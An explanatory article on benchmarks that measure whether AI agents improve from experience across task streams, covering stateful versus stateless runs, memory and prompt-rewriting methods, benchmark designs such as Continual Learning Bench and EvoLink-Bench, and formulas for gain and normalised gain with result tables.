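# Benchmarks for evaluating self-improving agents across multiple domains

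## What a self-improving agent is and why ordinary benchmarks miss it

A self-improving agent is an AI agent that changes itself as a result of its own work in order to do later work better. Many papers call such agents "self-evolving". The change can be as small as a line in a notes file or as extensive as new model weights. Researchers test these agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and often rank the scores on a public leaderboard. Most benchmarks for language models start the model afresh on every task, so their scores measure how good an agent is at the start but not whether it improves with practice. Since 2024, researchers have built a separate group of benchmarks to measure that improvement.

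Suppose a company connects a language model to its sales database so employees can ask questions in plain English. The model itself only takes in text and produces more text. Software around it supplies its instructions, runs the database queries it writes, stores any notes and decides when to stop. This software is the *harness* (sometimes called a "scaffold"), and the model and harness together are the *agent*. On Monday someone asks how many refunds the company paid in March. The database is new to the agent, so it uses a dozen queries to find the table that holds refunds and to learn that one table stores prices in cents and another in dollars. On Tuesday someone asks for refunds by region. A new employee would be faster the second day because they would remember what they had learned, but the agent will be faster only if something from Monday was saved.

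The questions that arrive day after day form a *task stream*. In a *stateful run*, the agent keeps whatever it picked up from earlier tasks in the stream. In a *stateless run*, the evaluator resets everything before each task. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), whose six domains include a database much like this one, defines the difference by what the agent's behaviour π can depend on. In a stateless run it is π(xₜ), where xₜ is the current task, and in a stateful run it is π(xₜ, Hₜ₋₁), where Hₜ₋₁ is the record of all earlier tasks and the rewards they earned. The model, harness and questions are the same in both runs.

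There is less agreement on how much an agent must do for itself to count as self-improving. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) requires that the change come from the agent's own experience, that it persist and alter later behaviour, and that the agent have some means of exploring or starting to learn on its own initiative. An agent that only carries its whole conversation forward meets the first two conditions and arguably fails the third, yet it is a standard entry in these benchmarks. The survey applies no strict cut-off and instead describes a range from "proto-evolution" to "strong self-evolution".

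Persistence is the condition that matters most for measurement because it rules out retries. An agent that reads an error message and writes a better query has recovered within one task, but may carry nothing over to the next. For this reason, *EvoLink-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) scores recovery within a task separately from improvement that persists across tasks.

### What can change

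| What changes | In the database case |
|---|---|
| Context: the text the model reads with each question | Monday's queries and answers stay in the conversation, or the instructions gain a warning about cents and dollars |
| Memory: a store outside the conversation | A note on the refunds table, which the harness looks up when a question mentions refunds |
| Skills: procedures for reuse | A working query that joins refunds to regions, saved under a name |
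| Harness code | A new step that lists all column names before the first query |
| Weights: the numbers inside the model | Further training on the agent's own successful answers |

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies self-improvements mainly by whether they change the model's weights or another part of the agent. Changes to the weights are slower and more stable, while other changes are usually quick and easy to undo.

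The methods that recur in published results all leave the model's weights unchanged. The simplest keeps the full history in the context, so the model rereads every earlier question, query and piece of feedback until it reaches the context limit. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2023) has an agent practise on training tasks, draw written insights from its successes and failures, and then attempt new tasks with those insights and the most similar past successes in its context. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant et al., 2025) extracts facts from a conversation and has a model decide whether each one adds to, amends or cancels a stored memory. *A-MEM* (Xu, Mei et al., 2025), modelled on the Zettelkasten system of linked index cards, connects each new note to related ones and may rewrite the old notes. In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan et al., 2025), the agent judges, without seeing the right answer, whether an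 attempt succeeded, and stores short strategies from both successes and failures.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ACE, which treats the context as a playbook of separate entries and makes small edits to it after each task. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents a method of the same name that rewrites an agent's prompts after a model reads records of the agent's runs. It creates new versions from prompts that do best on at least one task, so it doesn't rely on a single prompt that does best overall.

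Any of these changes can also make an agent worse. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday applications such as email, Zhang and colleagues tracked a method that rewrites all its notes at every step. At step 60, the notes were 18,282 tokens (word fragments) long and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model shortened them to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the same model reached without notes. ACE makes small edits to avoid this failure.

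### Why a high score says nothing about learning

Ordinary benchmarks treat tasks as independent mainly because it is convenient. Evaluators can run hundreds of tasks at once, in any order, and average the results into a single number that is easy to compare. In a talk transcribed in Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Parth Asawa described this practice as pretending that the model is "amnesic". A benchmark that measures learning loses this convenience. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out in *LifelongAgentBench* that the older agent benchmarks WebArena and AgentBench save time by running tasks in parallel, whereas what a learning agent knows at task 50 depends on which 49 tasks it has done and in what order.

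Suppose two agents each face 100 questions about the company database. The first answers 80 correctly whether or not the evaluator resets it. The second answers 60 correctly with resets and 75 without. An ordinary benchmark accurately reports scores of 80 and 60, but doesn't show that the second agent gained 15 correct answers from experience while the first gained none. A stateful run alone wouldn't show this either, since the first agent still scores higher, 80 to 75.

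Gao and colleagues define a self-evolving agent's objective as maximizing its total score over the stream of tasks, Σ U(Πⱼ, Tⱼ), where Πⱼ is the agent's state when it starts task Tⱼ and U is its score on that task. This is a sensible goal for the agent's owner, but the total is a poor measure of learning because a strong agent that never changes can score highest. Isolating what experience contributed requires comparing runs with and without accumulated experience on the same tasks.

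Feeding an existing benchmark's tasks to a stateful agent one after another doesn't help much either. Asawa gives the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, where solving one problem does little to help with the next. If the tasks have nothing in common, an agent's failure to improve across them is not evidence that it cannot learn.

### Two questions under one name

Benchmarks for self-improvement test two abilities. One is doing later tasks better because of earlier ones, and the other is improving an agent or model that the evaluator supplies. In the database example, a test of the first ability compares the agent's answers on Tuesday with and without its experience from Monday. To test the second, the evaluator supplies either the code of a weak question-answering agent or a small model and a budget for training it, then scores the resulting agent or model on held-out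 questions.

An agent can be good at learning from its own experience and bad at building better AI systems, or the reverse. It might write an excellent harness on the first attempt but learn nothing from doing so because it keeps no record of how it did it. Another agent might take careful notes on a database but have no idea how to train a model. Published work does not always separate the two abilities. *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026) cites benchmarks for both: ContinualSkillBench and EvoMemBench cover an agent's own skills and memory, while RSIBench-Data and AI4AI-Bench cover the research that goes into building better systems. RSI Bench also belongs to the second group. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which each improved system helps to produce the next.

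Results for the same method can reflect different abilities, depending on how it was tested. Zhang and colleagues tested ACE both online and offline. In the online test, the agent answered each test task with its current context and then updated that context. In the offline test, it built the context on training tasks, and the evaluators scored the finished version on separate tasks. GEPA also works offline. Offline results are more relevant to the second question, since they measure what an improvement process has produced. The online figure is more useful to a reader who wants to know whether an agent will get better during use.

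### From StreamBench to the benchmarks of 2026

Programs that modify themselves are much older than language models. Ren and colleagues describe EURISKO, a system from the early 1980s that edited its own problem-solving rules, and note that its success depended heavily on a user who removed unproductive rules by hand. Language-model agents that learned from experience, such as ExpeL, appeared in 2023, before there was a common test for them.

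*StreamBench* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2024) was the first such benchmark. It took seven existing datasets, covering database queries, Python programming, tool use, medical diagnosis and question answering, and shuffled each into a fixed sequence. After each answer, the agent learned only whether it was correct. The score was the average over the whole sequence, and the evidence of learning came from comparing methods that used past items with methods that did not.

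StreamBench's lasting finding is that storing only correct answers can help an agent more than storing all its answers. On the medical dataset, where the agent chooses among 49 diagnoses, three small models of the time averaged 53% with no memory, 54% with a memory of all past answers marked right or wrong, and 71% with a memory of only the correct ones. On the Python questions, storing all answers did slightly worse than having no memory. StreamBench's weakness is that it used static datasets whose items were not designed to be linked, so any help from earlier items was accidental.

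LifelongAgentBench (May 2025) deliberately links its tasks through shared skills. Zheng and colleagues wrote or adapted 1,396 tasks in three environments (a database, an operating system and a knowledge graph, which stores facts as a network) and labelled each task with the skills it needs, such as one or more of 22 kinds of SQL operation. To measure how closely two tasks are related, they calculated the share of each task's skills that the other also needs, then took the harmonic mean of the two shares. If one task needs four skills, another needs six, and three are common to both, the shares are 0.75 and 0.5 and the relatedness is 0.6. The agent worked through the tasks strictly in order.

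Their experiments also showed that more experience can stop helping. On database tasks, a small Llama model from 2024 improved from 19% to 78% as the number of recent successes in its context rose from none to 64. On operating-system tasks, it improved from 43% to 50% with four examples but fell to 42% with 32. However, each database task created a new table and deleted it afterwards, so the agent could carry over how to write a certain kind of query but could never learn where a particular company stores its refund records.

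In *Evo-Memory*, Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025) ran more than ten memory methods through the same loop of searching the memory, answering and updating, on ten datasets. They also distinguished recall from the reuse of experience. For example, an agent with recall can repeat the solutions of a quadratic equation it once solved, while one that reuses experience has kept the formula. In their view, StreamBench mostly measured whether agents retain facts, and LifelongAgentBench did not address how memory is organised.

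A simple method that looks up similar past tasks beat several more elaborate designs. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it averaged 0.59 on the single-answer datasets, compared with 0.54 without memory, and some of the other memory methods scored below 0.54. Such small differences are weak evidence, since many of those datasets consist of competition and exam questions that have little in common.

Far more benchmarks appeared in 2026, and many of them address a specific gap in the earlier ones. Continual Learning Bench, released in June, requires every task to involve facts that an agent can discover only during the run. *AgentStream* (2026) runs several existing benchmarks in sequence and varies whether memory stays within one benchmark or carries over to the next. *S3Gym* (2026) separates learning from experience into trying strategies, judging the results and changing later decisions, so that researchers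 can trace a failure to one of these steps.

*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (September 2026) introduced EvoPathBench, which has 1,800 streams built on financial market data. The evidence stays consistent in a third of the streams, unrelated learning comes between two tests of the same ability in another third, and the underlying rule reverses in the rest. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) uses newly written text games with hidden rules to keep models from relying on what they learned in training. It also includes human players, the best of whom reached higher peak scores than any model or self-evolving method in the comparison.

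EvoLink-Bench, from late November, focuses on dependence between tasks. Chen and colleagues compared eleven other benchmarks and found only three in which a later task requires the output or a decision of an earlier one. They chose the comparison's four criteria themselves, and only their benchmark meets all four. They also added a condition between stateless and stateful, in which the agent keeps its earlier state but no longer updates it.

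In *AstronautBench*, Yu and Tian (2026) question whether any single score is enough. Their agent plays Outer Wilds, a game in which the world resets every 22 minutes and only the player's knowledge carries over. They record what the agent knows, whether it observed the evidence for that knowledge, and how far it gets in the game. Over eight episodes with planners built on GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, the three measures did not move together.

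## Choosing tasks in which earlier work can help later work

A stream of unrelated tasks cannot show learning, so anyone building a stream has to find or create a connection between its tasks. Asawa and colleagues admit a stream to Continual Learning Bench only if it meets three criteria.

The first is *headroom*, or room for improvement. An agent new to the stream should score well below the maximum, and what it lacks must be knowledge specific to that stream that general training could not have supplied. In the Snorkel AI talk, Asawa gave the example that if GPT-6 learns in the same way as GPT-5, it should not do better on the benchmark just because it is stronger. No real stream fully meets this requirement, since a stronger model also writes better database queries on its first attempt, so evaluators still need the stateless run.

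The second criterion is *shared structure*, meaning facts or regularities common to the tasks, such as the layout of a codebase or the habits of an opponent. The agent has to work out this structure for itself. The third is usable feedback. Error messages, failed tests or correct answers must give the agent a way to tell which of its guesses to keep. If a stream fails any of these criteria, an agent that learns well may look the same as one that doesn't learn.

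Two of the benchmark's authors check each proposed stream against the criteria, and two or three specialists in the field then review its specification. The specialists judge whether a practitioner would recognise the work, whether knowledge from the early steps would help later, and whether the improvement would be clear within the length of the stream. Each specialist spent an average of 2.14 hours per round of review, and the authors revised the streams in response to the reviews. The specialists' judgement that a learner would improve rests on a description, which is weaker evidence than seeing a person or a program improve.

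The six streams that passed contain 301 tasks between them.

| Stream | Length | What an agent can carry forward | What changes along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database Exploration | 40 questions | Table names, units, gaps in the data | A database migration after question 20 |
| Codebase Adaptation | 19 bug fixes | Where the important code is, how to run the tests | A switch to a second codebase after the ninth fix |
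| Blind Spectrum Monitoring | 90 radio scans | A map of 13 channels, including silent ones | More channels become visible after scans 30 and 60 |
| Exploitable Poker | 120 hands | The opponent's fixed betting policy | Four changes of opponent, two of them to an earlier one |
| Cohort Studies | 20 reports | Factors in patient survival common to five studies | A new study, with its own coding, every four reports |
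| Sales Prediction | 12 yearly forecasts | Growth rates and the effect of price on demand | The visible store and the irrelevant data columns |

Only some of the changes in the last column are *concept drift*, in which the environment changes and makes part of the agent's knowledge wrong. Examples are the database migration and a new poker opponent, against whom the old strategy may lose money. In the other forecasting and monitoring streams, the underlying facts stay the same and only the agent's view of them changes, so an agent that throws away its old notes when the data start to look different will do badly.

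### Inside Database Exploration

The database holds Amazon reviews and product data for 50,000 products in each of three categories: office products, electronics and musical instruments. A specialist wrote the 40 questions by hand. The agent gets no description of the ten tables and may run up to 15 exploratory queries before answering each question.

Asawa and colleagues altered the data to resemble a badly kept company database. They shortened the column names, so that "price" became "prc". Prices are in whole cents for electronics but in dollars for the other two categories. Electronics has no table of product attributes and musical instruments have no table of categories, so a query that works for one group can fail for another. They also added decoys, such as an out-of-date average rating that exists for only 30% of office products. Since they invented these quirks, a model could not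 have learned them from its training data.

A correct answer after *q* exploratory queries earns 1 − *q*/15, and a wrong answer earns 0. Question 8 is about the number of verified purchases in electronics. An agent that already knows which table holds the electronics reviews, and that the column "vrf" marks verified purchases, needs one query and earns 0.93. By the paper's estimate, an agent without this knowledge would need two or three, earning 0.87 or 0.80. Saving queries therefore adds about 0.1 to the reward on a question like this, while turning a wrong answer into a right one can add nine times as much. In the learning curves for the benchmark's top-ranked system, the stateless reward often fell to zero while the stateful reward did not. Much of the benefit of keeping state therefore came from answering correctly, although the paper describes the stream as a test of efficiency.

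The migration after question 20 makes four changes:

- Electronics gains a column of updated prices, and the old price column stays.
- Office products gain a new column for verified status, with values in only 70% of rows.
- Separate year and month columns replace the review date for musical instruments, and 30% of the original dates disappear.
- The attributes table for musical instruments loses some rows and gets the suffix "_legacy", and a new table takes over its role.

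The price change is probably the hardest to catch, because an agent that relies on its notes will query the old column and get outdated prices without an error message. Erasing all the notes would also be a mistake, since other facts, such as the name of the electronics review table, remain true.

Anyone repeating the test should establish whether the model is warned about the migration. Asawa and colleagues describe noticing the migration as part of the challenge, but Asawa said in the talk that the model receives a warning. A warning makes the problem easier because the agent then only has to find out what changed.

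### Can a stream reuse an existing benchmark?

Designing streams like this takes a lot of work, but Asawa and colleagues argue that their criteria rule out the easier option of lining up tasks from an existing benchmark. Their first reason is that ordinary benchmark tasks, like the AIME problems mentioned earlier, share too little with one another. Their second is that these tasks test what a model learned in training, so a strong enough model can solve them without learning anything during the run.

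Their own benchmark shows that the argument applies to careless chaining, not to all reuse. Codebase Adaptation takes its 19 bug reports from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues. To form a stream, they kept only issues from two Python libraries, tablib and tenacity, that had a substantial description and a fix of moderate size. They then took the most recent series that spanned no more than a year and had no gap longer than 120 days. The reward is higher when the agent takes fewer steps, so an agent that can already fix every bug can still improve by finding the right file sooner.

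This doesn't fully answer their second point, however, because both libraries are public and a model may know their layout from training. The top-ranked system's stateful and stateless curves overlapped throughout this stream. This could mean that the model had little left to learn about the code, or that the agent failed to use its experience.

In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) reuse existing tasks and control how they relate. Their sources include BigCodeBench-Lite-Pro for programming and BrowseComp+ for research questions. In what they call a compositional stream, an early task produces a partial solution, a piece of evidence or a workflow that a later task can use. A naive stream doesn't guarantee this. They test memory designs on both kinds of stream, which tests Asawa's first point experimentally.

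The naive streams revealed little difference between memory designs, while the compositional streams showed more clearly which designs took up new knowledge. Asawa is therefore right that loosely related tasks are a poor test of learning, but existing tasks can be a useful test if researchers control how they relate to each other. The naive streams were still useful because they could expose memories that made the agent worse.

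Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoAgentBench*, looked for existing relations between tasks. They began with 2,605 tasks from four benchmarks, covering web research, programming problems, software repair and professional office work. Three models attempted the tasks. Another model compared the successful and failed attempts and wrote down potentially reusable procedures, such as a way of searching or of verifying a fix, and when to use each one. Three model judges then decided which descriptions amounted to the same procedure, and specialists settled their disagreements. This reduced 7,326 descriptions to 170 procedures, called Abilities.

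Only 1,108 of the 2,605 tasks shared a sufficiently specific Ability with another task. More than half were therefore unusable for this purpose, which supports Asawa's view of ordinary benchmarks, but a substantial number remained. From these, the authors selected 528 training tasks and 267 test tasks, so that every test task shared an Ability with at least one training task. Each method learns only from the training tasks. The authors then compare the agent's test scores with and without the learned material.

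They also tested whether the links were useful by writing skills from the training tasks and giving the agent the skills that belonged to each test task's group. This condition, called Anchor, couldn't be deployed in practice because it depends on the curators' knowledge of how the test tasks are grouped. It raised the score in all 24 combinations of three models, two harnesses and four domains, by an average of 5.8 to 10.5 points depending on the model. Some increases were tiny (one was 0.4 points), but increases in all 24 cases are hard to attribute to chance.

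Each of the three automatic methods, by contrast, lowered the score in at least one combination. In the worst case, Memento, which looks up the most similar past task, cut one agent's success rate at software repair from 45.8% to 9.5%. Anchor's results had shown that the training tasks contained useful material, so the problem was how Memento stored or retrieved it. Experts could not have determined this by reviewing a task description.

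EvoAgentBench has no comparison like AgentCL's naive streams. Its main experiments use only linked test tasks, so they cannot show how much of a gain depends on the links. One result suggests that part of the gain does not depend on them. GEPA, which gives every test task in a domain the same rewritten prompt, gained 5.7 points on average with the model Gemma-4-31B, almost as much as Anchor. On software repair it gained about twice as much as Anchor, so a general instruction seems to have helped more there than a procedure chosen for the particular task.

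Grouping tasks by topic is a poor way to find tasks that can be solved in similar ways. An earlier version of *EvoAgentBench*, described on the benchmark's project page, grouped tasks by topic, code repository or occupation and included competition mathematics. Learned material lowered the mathematics score in 13 of 16 combinations of method, model and harness. EverMind, the company behind the benchmark, explains that problems from different branches of mathematics use words like "triangle" and "vertex" but need different techniques, so a search by similarity retrieves the wrong skill. The later version has no mathematics domain and links tasks by procedure.

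Neither AgentCL nor EvoAgentBench resolves Asawa's second objection. How to verify a bug fix well is general knowledge that the next generation of models may learn in training. Gao, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that models may have seen the source tasks before, and argue that this affects all methods alike. That is reasonable when comparing methods on the same model, but no method can help with a task if the model already remembers the answer. Gains on these benchmarks will probably shrink as models improve. Models are less likely to know invented column names already, at least until the published schema appears in training data.

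### Tasks that cannot be done without earlier ones

In the streams described so far, an agent with no memory could usually still solve a later task, though more slowly. Chen and colleagues' EvoLink-Bench includes some later tasks that such an agent cannot solve. It has two levels, one for facts and rules and one for skills.

The first level has 637 turns in 23 streams. In a typical sequence, a user explains a rule for grading evidence and later, without repeating it, asks the agent to apply it. The user then corrects part of the rule. A final question may test whether the agent has adopted the correction and kept the rest. In sequences that end with such a question, a median of 19 other requests separate the original explanation from the test. An agent that has forgotten the rule cannot work it out through general ability. Some exceptions apply to only one request, so the agent must also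 avoid treating them as permanent.

The skills level has 252 turns in 18 streams and reuses 181 tasks from six existing benchmarks. Most streams combine three skills, with five tasks for each. The last task for a skill is the test, and either zero, two, five or ten unrelated tasks separate it from the previous practice task. One stream splits machine-learning tasks into two parts. For example, the agent first builds tables of data about houses and later needs those tables to predict house prices.

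Making tasks depend on each other in this way ensures that earlier work affects later work, but it can reward agents more for keeping that work than for learning from it. The OpenCode harness with GPT-6.1 Terra scored 36 points higher on the first level when it kept its files and conversation, even though the evaluators had disabled updates after each task. On the level for skills, keeping them made almost no difference (0.07 points). Chen and colleagues present these figures as descriptions of particular runs, not as estimates of cause. Even so, the figures show why a benchmark with dependent tasks needs a run between the stateless and stateful ones, in which the agent keeps its files and conversation but updates are disabled.

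### Does revising an answer count as learning?

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), by the CLE Team, has 120 tasks from 12 occupational domains, including finance, healthcare, engineering and law. More than 50 professionals wrote the tasks. Each task has five levels, and the agent must pass one level to unlock the next.

In one task, the agent plays an engineer at a company whose chips use an old version of an open processor design. At level 1, it lists the bug fixes in the newer version that affect the company's chips. It then uses the list to explain why a counter gives wrong readings, adapts the fixes to the old design, and shows a security architect which fixes matter. At level 5, it writes notices for customers about two chips already on sale. A separate AI agent checks each submission against an average of 27 criteria, and the submission passes only if it meets all of them.

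The CLE Team ran 17 combinations of model and harness through the whole exam twice. In the first run, the agent could submit once per level. In the second, an agent that failed was told which broad category of criteria it had missed and could revise its work once. The chance to revise raised the share of completed levels by a median of 5.3 percentage points. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, completed 42.2% of levels in the first run and 47.7% in the second.

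These 5.3 points combine any lessons that agents carried over to different work with repairs to the submission in front of them, so they don't measure how much agents learned from one assignment for the next. An agent can score higher in the second run just by repairing that submission. The repair also unlocks later levels, which counted as failures in the first run because the agent never reached them. For example, Claude Opus 5 completed 253 levels in the first run and 286 in the second. Eight of the 33 extra levels were first levels, where the agent had no earlier level of the same task to learn from.

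In EvoLink-Bench, agents that retried after a failed submission eventually passed in 25% of cases with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 28% with GLM-5.3. These figures give a rough idea of how much repair alone can do, because any procedure for saving lessons from the task ran only after the retries had ended. They are not evidence that the agents saved anything for later.

Revision doesn't explain all of the variation between the two runs. OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 37 first levels when allowed one submission and 36 when allowed two, although a second submission should not reduce the number. Chance or unhelpful notes from earlier tasks could account for this.

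The CLE Team acknowledge that their comparison tests feedback and revision together. They propose a further run that resets the harness before each task, to measure what agents carry from one task to another. Their design would also allow a finer test within a task, because an evaluator can start an agent at any level and supply the files it needs from earlier levels. Comparing an agent's results on level 3 when it starts there with its results after completing levels 1 and 2 itself would show whether it had learned anything beyond what was in the files.

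A drawback of locking the levels is that the later ones, where experience should matter most, get the fewest attempts, and only on tasks where the agent has already done well. In the second run, the median system passed the first level in 62.5% of tasks but all five levels in only 8.3%, or ten tasks. In Continual Learning Bench, by contrast, the agent can see the next question even after a wrong answer.

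### The main designs compared

The table covers six benchmarks with several domains. The counts for StreamBench and LifelongAgentBench are those given by Gao, Hu and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Domains | Tasks | What may change | Feedback | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamBench | 5 | 9,702 | Context and memory | Correct or incorrect | Methods that use no past items |
| LifelongAgentBench | 3 | 1,396 | Past successes in the context | Whether the attempt succeeded | No past examples |
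| Continual Learning Bench | 6 | 301 in 6 streams | Any part of the agent; published runs change context and memory | Differs by stream; no scores in Cohort Studies | Same agent, reset before each task |
| EvoAgentBench | 4 | 528 for training, 267 for testing | Prompts, skills and stored cases, all built before the test | Results on training tasks only | Same agent with nothing learned |
| Continual Learning Exam | 12 | 120, with 600 levels | Memory, skills and other harness state in published runs | Pass or fail; category of failure in the second run | Run with one submission per level |
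| EvoLink-Bench | 9 at each level | 889 turns in 41 streams | Context, memory, harness or weights | Score and comments, with up to two retries | Reset run, and a run with state kept but not updated |

### Length, feedback, drift and cost

A longer stream gives the agent more time to learn. The streams in Continual Learning Bench have between 12 and 120 tasks, which Asawa called a compromise with cost, since people keep learning over hundreds or thousands of tasks. If the gap between the stateful and stateless curves is still widening at the end, the stream was too short to show how much the agent could learn. In Sales Prediction, the top-ranked system's stateful reward had risen by the third forecast and then stayed up, so a longer stream of the same kind would mainly have made the estimate more precise.

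Stopping at a different point can even reverse the conclusion. In one EvoLink-Bench comparison, Chen and colleagues found that a harness with learning updates led the same harness without them by 4.3 points after a quarter of the stream, trailed it by 4.7 points halfway through and led by 1.2 points at the end. Each figure comes from a different set of tasks, so the swings don't necessarily mean that the agent learned, forgot and learned again.

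The order of tasks matters for a similar reason. *ContinualSkillBench* has five domains, each with 100 connected subtasks that become harder and offer more chances to reuse skills as the agent proceeds. Because the subtasks become harder, an agent's raw score could fall even while it is learning, so its improvement can be measured only by comparison with a baseline on the same subtasks.

When a stream of tasks gives too little feedback, an agent's scores tend to stay flat both with and without memory. In Cohort Studies, the agent gets no score between reports and has to learn by checking whether the five studies agree. In the talk, Asawa listed correct answers, error messages and human comments as examples of the feedback a stream needs, but Cohort Studies provides none of these on the agent's predictions. The top-ranked system's results stayed near zero with and without memory.

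The stream may still be learnable. The specialists thought the structure could be learned, and Asawa quoted a model that dismissed relevant data around the fifteenth report because it mistook them for data from a different study. Feedback can also be too specific. If scores jump when the agent retries a task but don't rise on the next task, the comments probably help the agent fix its answer without teaching it anything reusable.

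Overlapping curves have different causes depending on their height. If both are near the maximum, there was little room to improve. If both are near zero, the tasks may be too hard or the feedback too weak. In between, either the tasks have little in common or the agent failed to use what they share. An evaluator can separate those two explanations by giving the agent the shared structure directly, as Anchor does, and seeing whether the score rises. Asawa and colleagues ran a similar test in poker, where the top-ranked system's curves also overlapped. Their simulated expert, which knew each opponent's policy, won 9.49 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hand. An agent could therefore gain a lot by learning the policies, though the luck of the cards may have made them hard to infer from a few dozen hands.

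A stateless run of the same tasks makes drift easier to interpret. In Database Exploration, the questions after the migration differ from those before it, so a drop in the stateful score could mean that the second set is harder, in which case the stateless score should drop too. If only the stateful score falls and it later recovers, the agent relied on outdated knowledge for a while and then corrected it. A stateful score that stays below the stateless one suggests that the agent never corrected that knowledge. If neither score changes, the migration probably didn't affect anything the agent was using.

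These checks need extra runs, and stateful runs are slow. Claude Opus 5's second run through *Continual Learning Exam* cost $721 and took 59 hours. Five such runs would cost about $3,600, not counting any runs with resets. Asawa and colleagues could repeat most of their stateful runs five times because their streams are short, while Chen and colleagues tested their agents on only a selection of streams. On a fixed budget, a shorter stream with repeated runs and a stateless baseline is usually better than a long stream that the evaluator can run only once.

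## Calculating how much an agent gained from experience

Once an evaluator has a stateful and a stateless run of the same tasks, the gain is a subtraction. For each task *t*, Asawa and colleagues define it as

gₜ = stateful rewardₜ − stateless rewardₜ

If the agent receives a reward of 0.93 on a question about refunds with its notes and 0.80 without them, the gain on that question is 0.13. Subtracting task by task largely cancels out differences in difficulty, because a hard question usually lowers both rewards. Adding up the gains gives the total for the stream, and dividing that by the number of tasks gives the average.

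### Gain, normalised gain and normalised reward

Average gains are hard to compare when agents start at different levels or when streams use different units, such as big blinds in poker and a score between 0 and 1 for database questions. *Normalised gain* divides the gain by the room the agent had for improvement:

normalised gain = (stateful − stateless) / (maximum − stateless)

The formula comes from physics education. In a 1998 survey of about six thousand students in introductory mechanics courses, Richard Hake divided each class's improvement on a test by the largest improvement the class could have made. His baseline was the students' score before the course. An evaluator can also put the same agent through the same tasks with its experience removed, which a teacher cannot do with a student.

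*Normalised reward* uses the same kind of fraction but replaces the agent's own baseline with one fixed reference for everybody:

normalised reward = (stateful − reference) / (maximum − reference)

Continual Learning Bench normalises each system's reward using GPT-5.4's stateless score in the simplest harness as the reference. A system's normalised reward therefore stays the same when other systems are added to the comparison.

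Suppose that the maximum is 1, the reference is 0.50, and two agents get these scores:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless score | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Stateful score | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| Gain | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Normalised gain | 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25 | 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30 |
| Normalised reward | 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.10 | 0.36 / 0.50 = 0.72 |

A has the larger gain and B has the larger normalised gain. A company that already uses one of these agents and wants to know how much its memory helps should look at the plain gain, which is 0.15 for A and 0.06 for B. A researcher comparing how well the two agents learn might prefer normalised gain, because B had only 0.20 left to gain and gained 30% of that. Someone choosing an agent for the job should look at the stateful score or the normalised reward. B is far ahead on both, but only because it started so much higher, and experience narrowed its lead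 from 0.40 to 0.31.

Normalised gain is unstable when the starting score is near the maximum. An agent that goes from 0.95 to 0.97 has a normalised gain of 0.40, which a few lucky answers could produce. Losses also count for more when the starting score is high. A drop of 0.20 gives −1.0 from a starting score of 0.80, but only −0.33 from 0.40.

The result also depends on whether an agent could reach the maximum. In Database Exploration, a score of 1 requires answering all 40 questions correctly without a single exploratory query, but an agent can't count the verified purchases in a database without querying it. In Codebase Adaptation, a score of 1 requires fixing every bug in one step. An agent with a normalised gain of 25% may therefore have learned more than a quarter of what it could have learned.

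### Results from Continual Learning Bench

Asawa and colleagues tested 12 systems, each combining a model with a way of keeping experience. They ran every system five times per stream except Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which they ran only once on most streams. For the repeated runs, they changed the order of tasks where the design allowed it.

In the table, "full history" means the whole conversation stays in the context, and "notepad" means the model keeps a page of notes for itself. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. Reward and gain are normalised and averaged over the six streams, with 95% confidence intervals. The cost is for one pass through all six streams.

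| System | Model | Reward (%) | Gain (%) | Cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 ± 4.1 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 30.4 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 18.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 ± 7.1 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1 ± 6.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 18.3 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2 ± 4.4 | 19.5 ± 4.1 | 49.6 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0 ± 3.3 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 14.3 |
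| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0 ± 4.7 | 16.4 ± 3.8 | 7.6 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 6.6 | 14.6 | 27.2 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6 ± 2.7 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 62.8 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 ± 5.7 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 31.5 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.2 ± 3.4 | 9.4 ± 3.0 | 13.3 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6 ± 4.1 | 6.2 ± 3.8 | 15.2 |

Full history with Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first on both reward and gain. Its public leaderboard entry from Asawa and colleagues shows a slightly lower gain, 0.241. Gain is averaged across streams, and it varied widely between them. Applying the formula to the paper's totals gives a normalised gain of 71% in Sales Prediction, 25% in Database Exploration and 3% in poker.

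The paper concludes that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. The fairest test is among the systems that use GPT-5.4, since they share a model. In that group, full history clearly beat ACE and the notepad, but Mem0 gained just as much for the same cost. Mem0's reward was lower, though the confidence intervals overlap widely. Short streams may also have helped full history, because a history of 12 to 120 tasks is much easier to keep in context than one of several thousand.

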